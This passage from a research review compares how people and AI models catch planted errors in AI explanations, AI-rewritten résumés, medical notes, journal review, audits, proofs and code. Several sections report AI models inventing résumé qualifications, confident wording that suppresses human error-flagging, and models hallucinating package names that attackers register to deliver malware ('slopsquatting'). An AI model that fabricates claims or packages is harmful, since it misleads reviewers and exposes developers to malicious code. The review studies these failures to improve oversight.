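Park and colleagues also counted the workers who missed an error and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. They made up 27.5% of the people shown an omission, 14.5% of those shown a contradiction and 13.0% of those shown a fabrication. Dividing by the share who missed each kind of error shows that 45%, 47% and 39% of the people who missed it gave such a rating. On these figures, people who missed an omission were no more likely to agree with or trust the model than people who missed a contradiction, and omissions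 misled more people only because more of them went undetected. An appendix to the paper gives higher rates for omissions (42% with a correct verdict and 35% with a wrong one) and rates of 9% to 14% for the other errors. If those are right, people who missed an omission were also more likely to rely on the model than people who missed another kind of error.

### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the explanations sounded by adding or swapping a few words, such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged versions and "without doubt" in the confident ones. Workers flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. In the statistical model, confident wording cut the odds of a flag by about 39% compared with neutral wording, and the effect was clearest for omissions. Confident wording made no measurable difference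 to agreement or trust.

Those percentages appear to include the sound explanations, since the average for the three kinds of error alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less willing to object, but it's less clear that it made them worse at recognising errors.

### Models judging the same explanations

Park and colleagues also gave the explanations and pictures to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models with downloadable weights. The models caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the fabrications and 30–68% of the omissions. Newer models now outperform all six, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the models, like the human participants, caught omissions least often.

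The wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers compared three prompts for a model acting as judge. The first asked the generic question the workers had answered. The second defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the model to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The table gives detection rates, with d′ in brackets.

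| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions | Contradictions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question | 20% | 31% (0.3) | 75% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) |
| Definitions of the errors | 20% | 79% (1.6) | 98% (2.9) | 99% (3.2) |
| Search for missing premises | 50% | 90% (1.3) | 82% (0.9) | 80% (0.8) |

Given the definitions, the model caught many more omissions without raising more false alarms. The instruction to search for missing premises increased the detection rate for omissions further, but d′ fell because the model now flagged half of the sound explanations. It also got worse at catching the other errors.

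Suppose 50 explanations in a batch of 1,000 contain an omission and the rest are sound. With the definitions, the model would catch about 40 omissions and raise 190 false alarms. With the targeted prompt, it would catch 45 and raise 475. Somebody would have to deal with 285 more false alarms to catch about five more omissions.

The 79% figure may be too high because of how the researchers prepared the material. They had GPT-5.2 check each altered explanation against the same definitions, and they redid any in which it didn't find the intended error. Few omissions that such a model cannot recognise would have remained.

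A supervisor also has to know which errors to define. Park and colleagues point out that what a model catches depends partly on whether its operator already suspects that kind of error, and the errors that most need detecting may be ones nobody has thought of. Listing known error types still takes little effort and works better than asking whether anything is wrong.

### Asking the same model again

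If a model misses an error by chance, asking it again should help. Park and colleagues tested this by calling a model five separate times on each explanation, using 50 explanations of each kind. The model identified contradictions in 100% of calls and fabrications in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%.

If every omission were equally hard to spot and the calls were independent, the chance of catching an omission at least once in five calls would be

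1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 0.81

The actual figure was 42%, or 21 of the 50 omissions. The model missed the other 29 every time.

A rate of 28.4% over 250 calls is 71 detections, so the model caught each of the 21 omissions in about 3.4 of its five calls on average. Park and colleagues describe omission detection as "unstable across samples", but most of the variation seems to lie between omissions rather than between calls, since the model caught some omissions fairly reliably and missed the rest every time.

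More calls would therefore add little, and a majority vote would be no better, since it can't flag an error that no call flagged. Changing the question helped far more in the prompt comparison than repeating it did here. A different model might also help if it misses different errors, though the low omission rates across all six models suggest that they may miss some of the same ones.

### How common omissions are

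A low detection rate matters more if the error is common. Park and colleagues collected explanations of 200 scenarios from each of the six models and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. They report that roughly 56–68% of the explanations contained omissions. But the paper also reports that 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations contained any error, so 56–68% is probably the share of errors that were omissions.

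A model did the labelling, but two annotators agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample. Labellers must also judge how much an explanation needs to spell out, and a strict one will find omissions almost anywhere. With those reservations, omissions seem to be both the most common fault in these explanations and the one readers most often miss. Telling GPT-5.2 to stick to what it could see or read, and to state its uncertainty, lowered its error rate only from 23% to 19%.

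### Plausible and implausible fabrications

All the fabrications in Park and colleagues' experiment were meant to be plausible. A study of AI-written résumés gives some idea of how much that matters. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten made-up résumés three times for each of two job descriptions. Takano corrected the 60 results by hand, using a sheet that listed every true claim about the candidate and a fixed order of checks. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the unsupported claims before and after the corrections.

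| Unsupported content | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Listed skills or credentials the candidate lacks | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Inflated roles, duties or figures | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The table describes the work of one reviewer, Takano. Takano caught all six invented identities, but a perfect score on so few cases is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. Those cases were also unusually easy to spot because the original résumés had no names.

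Most of the claims in the table that survived review were fabrications rather than subtle reasoning errors. The largest group consists of claims with no basis in the original résumé. Unlike an invented name, these claims fit the candidate. A made-up responsibility in a marketing job looks like the real ones around it, so Takano had to compare it with the claim sheet to find it. Although Takano had the right answers, the review left almost half of these claims in place.

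The study also shows how much a specific instruction can help. The last step of Takano's protocol was to check the job's requirements. Each job description asked for one qualification that the candidate didn't have. Before the review, 47% of the rewritten résumés claimed it, and afterwards only 2% did. False qualifications that the job hadn't asked for fell only from 0.35 to 0.21 per résumé, or by about 40%. The requested qualifications may have stood out more for other reasons, but the contrast resembles the effect of the prompts in Park and colleagues' tests, where people and models both caught more when told what to check.

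Instructing the model to avoid errors worked better than having people remove them afterward. In a separate set of runs, Takano told the model not to add unsupported facts, inflate qualifiers or hide gaps. The résumés then contained an average of 0.92 unsupported claims, compared with 6.80 without the instruction and 2.82 after human review. Half of the résumés written under the instruction still contained at least one unsupported claim.

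In a smaller test, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, wrote 20 résumés that contained no invented identities but averaged 4.65 unsupported claims each. Twenty résumés are too few to establish a trend. But if models stop making conspicuous errors before subtle ones, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they are as careful as before.

### Fallacies and source labels

Readers' beliefs about who wrote an argument can also affect whether they notice its flaws. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Four groups each saw a different label, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. Humans had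 actually written all of the comments with AI assistance.

People rated sound comments 3.84 on average, with little difference between labels. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labeled "AI" and 2.59 when labeled "AI with human assistance", but 3.35 when labeled "human" and 3.37 when labeled "human with AI assistance". The gap between sound and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.4 points to about 0.5 when people thought a human was the main author. People in the two human-author groups also finished about three minutes sooner, though they were just as confident in their ratings.

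These results conflict with the experiment that Mercier and Sperber described, in which trust in a source did not seem to change how people evaluated its arguments. The shorter times suggest that people who trusted the author may have looked less hard for faults. If so, labelling a draft as AI-written doesn't make readers more alert than usual, since they did about as well with no label. The risk comes when a professional passes on an AI draft under their own name, because readers may then check its reasoning less carefully.

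Nahar and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the same comments, and the labels had little effect on their ratings. The models rated sound comments higher than fallacious ones by 0.70, 1.24 and 0.66 points, respectively. All three distinguished the two better than people who believed a human was the main author, but worse than people who saw no label. The comparison is approximate because people and models may use a five-point scale differently.

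People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, and false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones. The models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and to tradition. A person and a model could therefore each catch some fallacies that the other accepts. The study included no fabrications, so it can't show whether a trusted byline increases leniency towards invented facts as much as it does towards bad arguments.

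### Clinicians given wrong advice

Trials with doctors come closer to real review, although they seldom report results by type of error. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases after completing 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

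Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group when its advice was sound, then it lost about 28 points on the three cases with flawed advice.

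According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. These scores measure how much harm the errors did, but not how often the physicians noticed them. The registration describes the errors only as "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", which could include invented findings, misread findings and bad inferences from correct ones.

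An earlier experiment with radiologists tested a narrower kind of error, a wrong suggested category for a mammogram. Dratsch and colleagues, whose results appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

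Each wrong suggestion gave only a conclusion, with no invented finding to look up and no argument to fault. A radiologist could catch the error only by reading the image independently and trusting that reading over the machine's. Experience helped, as one would expect if detecting an error takes the same skill as doing the work, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

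The difficulty of checking seems to matter in other clinical work too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an AI system more as its output became harder to corroborate. It also notes that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Blanchard and colleagues found the same contrast outside medicine. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people relied less on wrong answers when they saw citations or visible inconsistencies. Unlike a citation, an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

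### Errors in AI-drafted medical notes

Doctors increasingly review notes that AI drafts from recordings of consultations. Studies of these systems mostly count naturally occurring errors, so they can't give detection rates. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians assessed 356 drafts and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. An omission here is something from the visit that the note leaves out, not a missing step in an argument. To notice one, the physician has to remember what the patient said, which gets harder after several more appointments. If physicians overlook omissions more often than invented details, the true gap between the two rates is larger than the reported one.

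Clinicians' edits to AI drafts also give some indication of which errors they notice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found frequent corrections to names, doses and details of tests, which are discrete facts that a clinician can check against memory or the patient's record. The edits don't show how many faulty inferences the clinicians read and left unchanged.

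In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident doctors edited summaries of hospital stays drafted by either physicians or a language model. Senior physicians then judged the edited summaries and found no difference in overall quality. The summaries that began as AI drafts were more complete, but even after editing they scored about one point worse for confabulation on a ten-point scale. The senior physicians attributed many of the confabulations to awkward language and mistakes in the order of events. A summary can list only events that took place and still get their order wrong, and the order often determines whether a symptom looks like a reason for a treatment or a consequence of it.

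## Planted errors in journal review, auditing and mathematics

Well before language models could write drafts, researchers planted errors to test the experts who check work for journals, accounting firms and mathematics departments. Most of these reviewers know the field, unlike the crowd workers who judged AI explanations, so the experiments can show which errors expertise helps to catch. Hardly any of the planted errors were fabrications. The closest equivalents are mistakes in arithmetic or copying, which, like fabrications, a reviewer can confirm with a simple check.

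### Flawed trials sent to journal reviewers

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine drug. The researchers had planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
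| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The results did not support the conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers failed to notice. They missed major errors in general about as often, detecting about 34% of them on average. The experiment provides little evidence about how well reviewers catch fabrications. The whole trial was fabricated, but a reviewer can't find out by searching that an unpublished trial never took place.

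A larger experiment had similar results. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, about 30% each time.

Reviewers caught the biased randomisation procedure more often than any other error. Trials assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups are alike at the start. If the procedure is biased, a difference in results may come from the patients rather than the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly poor at catching errors about the study's context. One plausible reason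 is that anyone trained to assess trials learns to check the randomisation, while judging the context requires knowledge of other research.

Reviewers may also notice more than they report. Times Higher Education published a letter from a reviewer who had been sent a paper with eight planted errors in an earlier *BMJ* experiment. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. An error count would treat the other five as missed. But stopping early can't explain most of the misses by reviewers who thought a paper publishable. They had more reason to list every fault that needed fixing, yet in both experiments they found fewer errors than the reviewers who rejected the paper.

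Training helped a little. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) compared the *BMJ* reviewers, who had been randomly assigned to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after training, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant when adjusted for earlier performance.

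Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group, compared with 76% of the untrained group). Rejection was the right verdict on papers this bad, but the experiment included no sound papers, so it can't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found no overall effect of training on the quality of reviews, although the results varied a lot between trials.

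The outcome of a study can affect how closely reviewers examine its methods. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010). They gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, one with a positive main finding and one that found no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version. They also rated the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both.

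This looks like belief bias in professional work, though reviewers may have welcomed the positive finding because it was more publishable rather than because they already believed it. Either way, the attractive result made them less likely to catch flaws unrelated to it.

### Contradictions in a published trial

If reviewers miss unsupported conclusions because inferences are hard to judge, they should do much better with numbers that cannot be right. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to find contradictions, which they called "discrepancies", in the tables and figures of a published stem-cell study.

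The article contained 39 errors, none of them planted. It reported that 18.1% of a control group of 200 patients had a lesion in a particular heart artery, which would be 36.2 patients. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The article also reported follow-up tests for patients who, according to the survival analysis, had already died or dropped out.

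Readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most noticeable one, a difference between the two groups in how well their hearts pumped at the start.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, 69% of crowd workers caught a contradiction. This percentage and Cole's measure different things, because the workers only had to say whether a short explanation contained an error, while Cole's readers had to list individual discrepancies. A closer comparison is the share of Cole's readers who found at least one discrepancy, which was still only 38%, even though there were 39 to find. The most likely explanation is that readers can notice a contradiction between two sentences if they remember the first while reading the second, but they have to multiply 18.1% by 200 to see that anything is wrong with it.

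Cole and colleagues told readers exactly what to look for, but many never did the arithmetic. When asked later what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Others had read the article as they would any other, comparing the two groups or thinking about what the results meant.

Half of the participants were medical students. Among all participants who reported their time, the typical time was 20 minutes. Experience helped only slightly. Readers who had published research and spent at least that long found 11.5% of the discrepancies.

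More readers would not necessarily have solved the problem. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to spot and readers had missed them independently, the chance that all 260 would overlook a particular one would have been

(1 − 0.047)²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Yet not one reader noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative values. Park and colleagues found blind spots of this kind when they put the same question to one model repeatedly, and a crowd of different people can evidently have them too.

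These misses count against the idea that reviewers mainly struggle with reasoning. Catching most of the discrepancies took only simple arithmetic or a comparison of two figures, which the readers could certainly do. Of the three factors described earlier, it was mostly checking that failed, as it does when nobody looks up an invented citation.

The article's history also shows how an error can survive after someone notices it. Critics had reported the discrepancies to the journal, which had the article re-examined and let it stand. The journal told readers about a duplicate publication but not about the internal discrepancies. After Cole and colleagues showed participants the full list of discrepancies, 154 gave an opinion on what should happen to the article. A third wanted a retraction, and only 6.5% would have left the article as it was.

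*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found discrepancies significantly more often in retracted articles, so a reader who can't judge a trial's methods may get a useful warning from its arithmetic. Discrepancies don't prove that a conclusion is wrong, however. A percentage may look impossible because the authors forgot to mention that data were missing for some patients.

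### Mechanical and conceptual errors in auditing

Auditors record their tests of a company's accounts in working papers, which colleagues review before the firm gives its opinion. Research on this review comes closest to directly comparing simple errors with errors of judgment. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, explain the field's two categories. Mechanical errors are wrong calculations or figures miscopied from elsewhere in the file. Conceptual errors are misapplied audit procedures or misread results, which lead the auditor to skip further work that the results called for.

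An auditor who copies an inventory total of £540,000 as £450,000 has made a mechanical error, similar to a slip, which a reviewer can find by checking the original record. Conceptual errors include misapplied principles and some omissions. For example, an auditor might find several false invoices in a sample and conclude, without testing more, that the sales figures are sound, even though every number in the working papers may be correct.

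Audit reviewers of different ranks miss different errors. Gold and colleagues report that in a 1994 study by Ramsay, senior auditors detected mechanical errors better than managers did, while managers were better at detecting conceptual errors. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower. Staff auditors, the most junior group, identified mechanical errors more accurately than seniors did, while seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately.

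Harding and Trotman describe auditors reviewing more conceptually as they rise in rank. This suggests that managers miss mechanical errors because they are looking for something else, presumably not because they are worse at arithmetic. Staff auditors probably miss conceptual errors because they don't yet know when a procedure is inappropriate or when a result calls for more work. Telling managers to check the sums might be enough to fix their trouble with mechanical errors, but staff auditors need training or a more knowledgeable colleague to catch conceptual ones.

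Doing the work first seems to help with reviewing it. In an experiment by Carrasco (2016), staff auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks found more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Organisations that have AI prepare the work and junior staff review it may therefore remove some of the practice that made those staff useful reviewers.

Harding and Trotman also found that a staff auditor combined with a senior outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. Some advantage follows from simple probability. Imagine that staff catch 60% of mechanical errors and 40% of conceptual ones, that seniors do the reverse, and that any two reviewers miss errors independently. A mixed pair would catch

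1 − (0.40 × 0.60) = 76%

of each kind. Two staff auditors would catch 84% of the mechanical errors but only 64% of the conceptual ones, for an average of 74% if the two kinds were equally common. Two seniors would have the same average.

In this example the mixed pair gains only two percentage points. It would gain more if people of the same rank tended to overlook the same errors, as Cole's readers did with the impossible patient. An organisation choosing a second reviewer for AI output should therefore consider whether that person misses different errors from the first reviewer, as well as how many they miss.

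According to Gold and colleagues, reviewers in these experiments rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in simplified settings. They cite one exception, a 2002 study by Owhoso and others in which industry specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry. Those specialists had the advantage of knowing which mistakes to expect, which reviewers of a new AI model may lack.

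*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) compared auditors' confidence in their review judgments with their accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer who claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. The study found that the auditors were overconfident, and it found no difference in calibration between staff and seniors or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

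If audit staff are less accurate on conceptual errors but equally overconfident about both kinds of error, they must also be less confident about the conceptual ones. They would then have some sense of which judgments are harder, without realising how often they get even the easier ones wrong.

Gold and colleagues tested whether auditors would report errors they noticed. More than 190 auditors in Germany considered a case in which they discovered an error after the formal review had ended. When the error was mechanical, they were more willing to report it in an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in one that blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own mechanical errors than a colleague's. Neither effect appeared for conceptual errors. A more forgiving office culture may therefore lead auditors to report more copying mistakes but not more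 errors of judgment.

### Proofs with true statements and faulty steps

Mathematics allows an unusually clean test of reasoning errors because every line of an invalid proof can be true. Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, gave 13 undergraduates a flawed argument that √n grows without limit as n increases. The argument was roughly that √n is always smaller than √(n + 1), so the sequence keeps increasing and therefore goes to infinity.

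The sequence does keep increasing and go to infinity, but the second fact does not follow from the first. The sequence 1 − 1/n also increases forever, and it never reaches 1. The argument relies on an unstated, false rule that all increasing sequences grow without limit, so a student who checks whether each sentence is true will find nothing wrong.

Six of the 13 students rejected the proof, and only two of them gave a mathematically sound reason. After the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten students rejected the proof. So most of the students knew enough to see the problem but hadn't asked themselves that question. However, asking about a particular line hints that something is wrong with it, and the students weren't given a sound proof to test whether they would object to any line the interviewer pointed at.

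*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) reports a study in which eight undergraduates judged four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. The arguments included a sound proof, and one of the flawed ones in effect proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². The students' first judgments were right 46% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. By the end of the interviews, after they had gone back over the arguments, 81% of their judgments were right.

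The students tended to concentrate on surface features, such as whether the algebra was correct. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) found a similar difference between beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians by tracking their eye movements. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of a proof. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were trying to work out what justified each step.

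In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber observed eight mathematicians judging purported proofs. They sometimes proved a doubtful step rigorously, but at other times they reasoned informally or tried examples. How they checked a proof depended partly on whether a student or another mathematician had written it, just as source labels affected scrutiny in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

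Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as an error. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. The argument starts from the usual formula for powers of x other than −1, with a convenient choice of constant:

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

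As k approaches −1, the left side becomes the integral of 1/x, and the right side approaches ln x. The conclusion is correct, but the argument is weak on the left side, where it assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

That assumption can fail, as it does for the function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else. The area under this function is always 1, but as n grows, its value at any fixed point eventually becomes 0, so the limit is 0 everywhere and the area under it is 0. The assumption holds for powers of x on an interval that stays away from zero, but a complete proof must justify it.

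About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument as a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their verdict. They apparently understood the objection but thought a short proof did not need the missing justification.

Like many of the omissions that Park and colleagues planted, this gap can be repaired without changing the conclusion. An experimenter who scores acceptance as a miss therefore takes one side in a professional disagreement. Fabrications rarely cause this difficulty, because two librarians will apply the same standard for whether a paper exists, even if one might search harder for it.

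### Checklists and the limits of expertise

The question that helped Alcock and Weber's students was a form of directed checking, in which someone tells the reviewer exactly what to examine. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues tested a more systematic version with 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each used a checklist tool to assess one manuscript that had already been through review at a medical journal.

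Reviewers used the tool to check whether a manuscript reported specific points within eight kinds of information that a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harms occurred. For a ninth item, they compared the main outcome in the manuscript with the one the researchers had registered, because researchers can make a disappointing trial look successful by switching to a more favourable outcome. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews supplied the correct answers.

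The beginners caught 83.6% of the inadequacies. The journals' own reviewers had caught 19.0%, even though the study counted a problem as caught if any of a manuscript's reviewers (2.5 on average) had mentioned it. The beginners also wrongly flagged more of the adequate items, 37.1% compared with the reviewers' 20.1%. The d′ values in the table are calculated from each group's hit and false-alarm rates.

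| Item | Beginners with checklist: detected / false alarms | d′ | Usual review: detected / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items | 84% / 37% | 1.3 | 19% / 20% | 0.0 |
| Trial registration | 89% / 5% | 2.9 | 11% / 12% | 0.0 |
| Randomisation method | 76% / 15% | 1.8 | 34% / 24% | 0.3 |
| Switched main outcome | 61% / 23% | 1.0 | 11% / 2% | 0.8 |
| Flow of participants | 92% / 79% | 0.6 | 18% / 21% | −0.1 |
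| Harms | 97% / 92% | 0.5 | 10% / 25% | −0.6 |

The usual reviewers' overall d′ of about zero doesn't mean they were incompetent. Nobody had asked them to go through these items, they had the rest of the manuscript to assess, and they may have wanted details that the experts considered unnecessary. But an editor who relied on their comments would have learned almost nothing about which items were incomplete.

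The checklist worked best for yes-or-no items, such as whether the report gave a trial registration. For harms, the beginners objected to nearly everything. The tool marked an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, while the experts did so only if the gap would obstruct a systematic review. Many of the false alarms could therefore be real but minor omissions. The checklist helped the beginners find omissions but not judge their importance.

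Of the errors here, the switched outcomes are most like a misrepresented source, because a reviewer can detect them by checking the paper against its public registry entry. The usual reviewers reported four of the 36 switches and raised only two false alarms. They seem to have rarely made this check, but to have been fairly reliable when they did. The beginners, using a tool that prompted them to check, found 22 switches but also raised 19 false alarms.

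Telling reviewers what to look for can backfire if the instruction is too broad. Bamber and Ramsay (2001, *Research Summary 13*) had 35 audit managers and 39 seniors review hypothetical working papers. Auditors told to concentrate on one kind of error took longer and made more mistakes than those who reviewed everything. A reviewer told to "look for conceptual errors" has to work out what belongs in that category, whereas the checklist listed particular pieces of information to look for on the page.

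Chauvin and colleagues suggest that beginners could screen manuscripts for incomplete reporting, leaving experienced reviewers to concentrate on problems that need their knowledge. The audit experiments support pairing beginners with experts in this way, as long as the experts don't assume that someone else has checked the numbers. Experts are more likely to catch misapplied principles and unsupported conclusions, but their expertise may also draw their attention away from errors that a beginner could find by checking the arithmetic.

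A checklist can pass on some of that expertise. An item such as "If the proof swaps a limit and an integral, does it include a justification?" would let a student catch a gap that a quarter of the mathematicians were willing to accept. The student would still need an expert to judge whether the gap mattered, and someone who knew about the condition would have to write the item.

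## Code review and errors that running the program does not reveal

Journal reviewers can't rerun a trial to check its conclusions, but programmers can run a program to check its code. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison argued that this makes invented functions the least harmful errors in AI-written code. A program that calls a nonexistent function stops with an error message, and the programmer can fix it. An AI agent that runs its own code can often fix the error itself. Willison sees the real risk in mistakes that produce no error message.

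Suppose a model writes a program to calculate the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. If the program calls an invented function, it crashes. If it returns the test's sensitivity by mistake, it prints 90% for the patient in the earlier example, with no sign of a problem. Willison added that AI-written code usually looks good, with sensible names and convincing comments, which can tempt people to skip testing it.

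Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, accepted this ranking but disagreed with Willison's criticism of developers who lose confidence in a model after it invents a function. Krycho thought their reaction was justified, because a tool that gets something so easy to check wrong will get subtler things wrong too. Neither offered data on whether the two kinds of error occur together. If they do, agents that repair their own invented functions remove a useful warning, since the developer sees only the repaired code, with any faulty logic still in it.

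Running a program exposes an invented function only if the program tries to call it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, note that some fabrications appear only on particular execution paths and may go unnoticed. In a language such as Python, a call to an invented function for handling lost network connections could remain in the code for months until a connection fails.

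### Invented package names

Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of other people's code published in public registries. When a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and upload malicious code under it. A developer who then follows the model's instructions will install the attacker's code without seeing any error. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

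Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code to measure how often the code referred to packages that don't exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find out in advance which names are worth registering.

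Newer models have the same problem. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 104 of the invented names were common to all five models. Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. But at least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

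Developers do install invented packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. The package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, although the count doesn't show how many developers were following a model's advice.

Looking up a package name is an imperfect way to catch a model's mistake. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented packages and found that half of the names it flagged were already in the Python registry, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A developer who checks only whether the package exists will accept these. This mistake is closer to misrepresenting a source, since the package is real but isn't the one the code needs. Existence checks also raise false alarms, because the name a Python program uses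 to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. Churilov had to withdraw 26 names from an earlier list of shared fabrications because the models had used them correctly.

Willison's argument works for invented functions but not for invented packages. With a package, the installation itself does the damage, so the developer has to check the name before installing it.

### Security defects caught and missed at Chromium OS

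In most software projects, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the program. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied which defects reviewers miss in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one that was found later.

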